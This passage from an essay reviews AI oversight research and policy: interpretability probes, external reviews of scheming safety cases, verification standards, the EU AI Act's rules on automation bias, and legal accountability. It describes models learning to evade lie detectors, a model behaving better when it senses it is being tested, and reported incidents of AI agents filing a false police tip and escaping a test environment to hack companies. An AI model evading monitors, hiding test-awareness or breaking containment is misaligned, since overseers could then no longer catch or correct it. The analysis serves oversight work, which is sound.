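Apollo also argues that signals in a model's activations are harder to suppress through training than its outputs are. This may be true if nobody trains the model against a detector that reads those signals, but a model trained against a lie detector can learn to evade it. Outside access would therefore help most if developers also kept evaluators' probes out of training.

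Apollo tests models for all the leading laboratories before release, and rules requiring deeper access would probably bring it more work. That is a reason to check its evidence, but other evaluators would need the access Apollo is asking for to do so.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers deserve credit for publishing these terms, but a reader can't know whether a more critical review would have appeared. METR expects different terms in future.

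Outsiders can still find important weaknesses from documents alone. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers objected that the company had assumed, but not shown, that people would oversee its AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees. The reviewers thought this unlikely. They expected AI systems to produce more work than people could review, and staff to trust the systems more and scrutinise them less over time.

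The reviewers also pointed out that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI, that software is no longer an independent safeguard. A probe would have the same problem if those systems had written its code.

### Using whichever method measurably helps

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Anthropic's announcement. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. They choose problems where their skills give them an advantage and judge progress by experimental results.

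In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model had done suspiciously well in tests of misalignment. The researchers found a direction *v* in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it as the model ran:

*h*′ = *h* − *α* *v*

Here *h* is the original activation and *α* sets how strongly to intervene. The misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. The researchers learned that the original score had been too good, even without a complete account of the network.

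On this view, companies have no general reason to prefer monitoring a model's internals over monitoring its text. If a text monitor catches more sabotage than a probe at the same cost, a company should use the text monitor.

The main risk is that researchers can measure only a substitute for what they care about. A team might spend a year improving a probe's AUROC on planted lies without making it better at detecting deception that arises by itself. The team would need a way to notice this, such as having other people test the probe on new kinds of cases. Researchers with a more ambitious goal face the same risk, since they also have to measure their progress.

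Two leading teams moved in the same direction, which suggests that full reverse-engineering was too slow to meet current needs. It may still be possible. The teams also follow each other's work, so their decisions are not independent evidence.

### Verifying a use instead of explaining a model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that a company need not be able to explain a model's internals before using it, because society has never required this of human experts. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without anyone understanding how her brain works, because she has passed exams, colleagues monitor her results, patients can sue, and a board can withdraw her licence.

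They also argue that authorisation should cover a particular use rather than a model in general, because a model's abilities vary so much between similar tasks. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a complex managerial problem.

Their standard, Verification Coverage, has six components. The table applies them to an invented company that wants to use a model to screen job applications.

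| Component | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the approved purpose? | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Would the company detect failures after release? | 1 |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | 1 |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | 0 |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set triggers for withdrawing the system? | 1 |

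If *v*ᵢ is the score for each component, the overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(*v*₁, …, *v*₆)

The average in the example is 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so the company may not use the system until applicants can appeal. Under this rule, a company cannot make up for a missing safeguard with excellent test results. Passing allows an institution to consider the use but does not oblige it to approve.

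Monitoring after release is often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a forward-looking study of how the device performed once on the market.

The comparison with surgeons has limits, because a surgeon's mistakes affect her own patients, whereas thousands of hospitals could use the same model and make the same mistake. Outcome monitoring also works best when failures are fairly common and easy to recognise, so a model that sabotaged one task in a million could keep an excellent record for a long time.

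"Verifier strength" is the hardest component to establish. Konrad and colleagues recognise this and ask how well checkers perform as a model's ability approaches their own. They also cite Wen and others, who found that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. A company that relied on people to verify difficult outputs would again face the problem of over-trust.

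Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study as evidence that understanding a model does not necessarily correct its outputs. The researchers detected information about hazards in a model's activations far more often than the model acted on it, a gap of 53 percentage points. This result supports internal monitoring at least as well as it supports the position of Konrad and colleagues, because a probe could have warned clinicians about hazards that the answer left out.

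Konrad and colleagues disagree with Lindsey and Apollo less than the paper's title suggests. Neither Lindsey nor Apollo asks for a complete explanation before a company may use a model, and Konrad and colleagues accept evidence from the model's internals as one of four kinds to consider, along with behavioural tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people. Their argument works best for uses such as lending, where a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, and less well for an agent whose output nobody can independently check.

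### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

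Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amended text of the Act gives the date that applies to each system.

Awareness alone is a weak remedy for over-trust. The medical students knew that the prescribing alerts were sometimes wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Article 14 gives tools for interpreting outputs as an example of what overseers may take into account, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect traces or activations.

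The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If reviewers accepted wrong matches at the 73% rate found in the puzzle experiments, two judging independently would both accept a wrong match 53% of the time. A second reviewer would probably help less than this in practice, because the same resemblance could mislead both.

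Overseers also need the means to act on what they find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that some warning signs appear only across many cases or are spread over several parts of a system. Fixing the fault may then require retraining the model or changing its data, which someone reviewing one decision at a time can't do.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that the gradual loss of skill Ibrahim and colleagues describe is a problem for such rules too. A company could satisfy Article 14 on the first day with a competent overseer who is much less competent five years later. Regular periods of work without the AI might help.

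### Accountability for AI that nobody can monitor

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. In one, agents from Anthropic submitted a false tip to a real police department, and in another, Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

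Their concern has a clear basis in ordinary legal practice. Courts often need to know whether someone acted deliberately, and they infer this from what the person wrote, said and did. An AI agent's reasoning trace is the nearest equivalent to a defendant's notes. If the agent leaves no readable reasoning, investigators may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from a mistake, or to work out which instruction led to it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a trace can leave out what actually produced the action.

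O'Keefe et al. (2025) also propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them to. Someone would have to verify that an agent refuses in real use as well as in tests, so this proposal depends on monitoring too.

A different approach focuses on the people behind the system. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's observable features, including its pursuit of goals and its safety design, as evidence of what humans intended, what they could foresee and whether they took enough care. A court would not need to establish what the AI was "thinking". After the Hugging Face breach, for instance, it could ask why OpenAI's trace monitor wasn't running on those agents. This approach gives companies a reason to install safeguards, but it helps less when a company took every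 reasonable precaution and the cause of the failure is still unknown.

In government agencies, by contrast, AI with readable reasoning could be easier to hold to account than human officials. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that an AI overseer could examine every decision an agency's AI makes, instead of a sample, and compare decisions to find inconsistencies. If interpretability also made it possible to inspect the reasoning behind decisions, agencies would have less need for some of the procedures that now substitute for such inspection. The article acknowledges that interpretability may never get that far. Until it does, removing appeals would be risky, because people affected by a decision often notice mistakes that an automated check misses.

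All these proposals depend on evidence that is still available after the incident. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. A law could require developers to keep these logs and the exact version of the model's weights, so that investigators could recompute the activations later. Storage would cost little compared with training the model, but the records could contain users' private data, so the law would also have to limit who may see them and how long companies may keep them.
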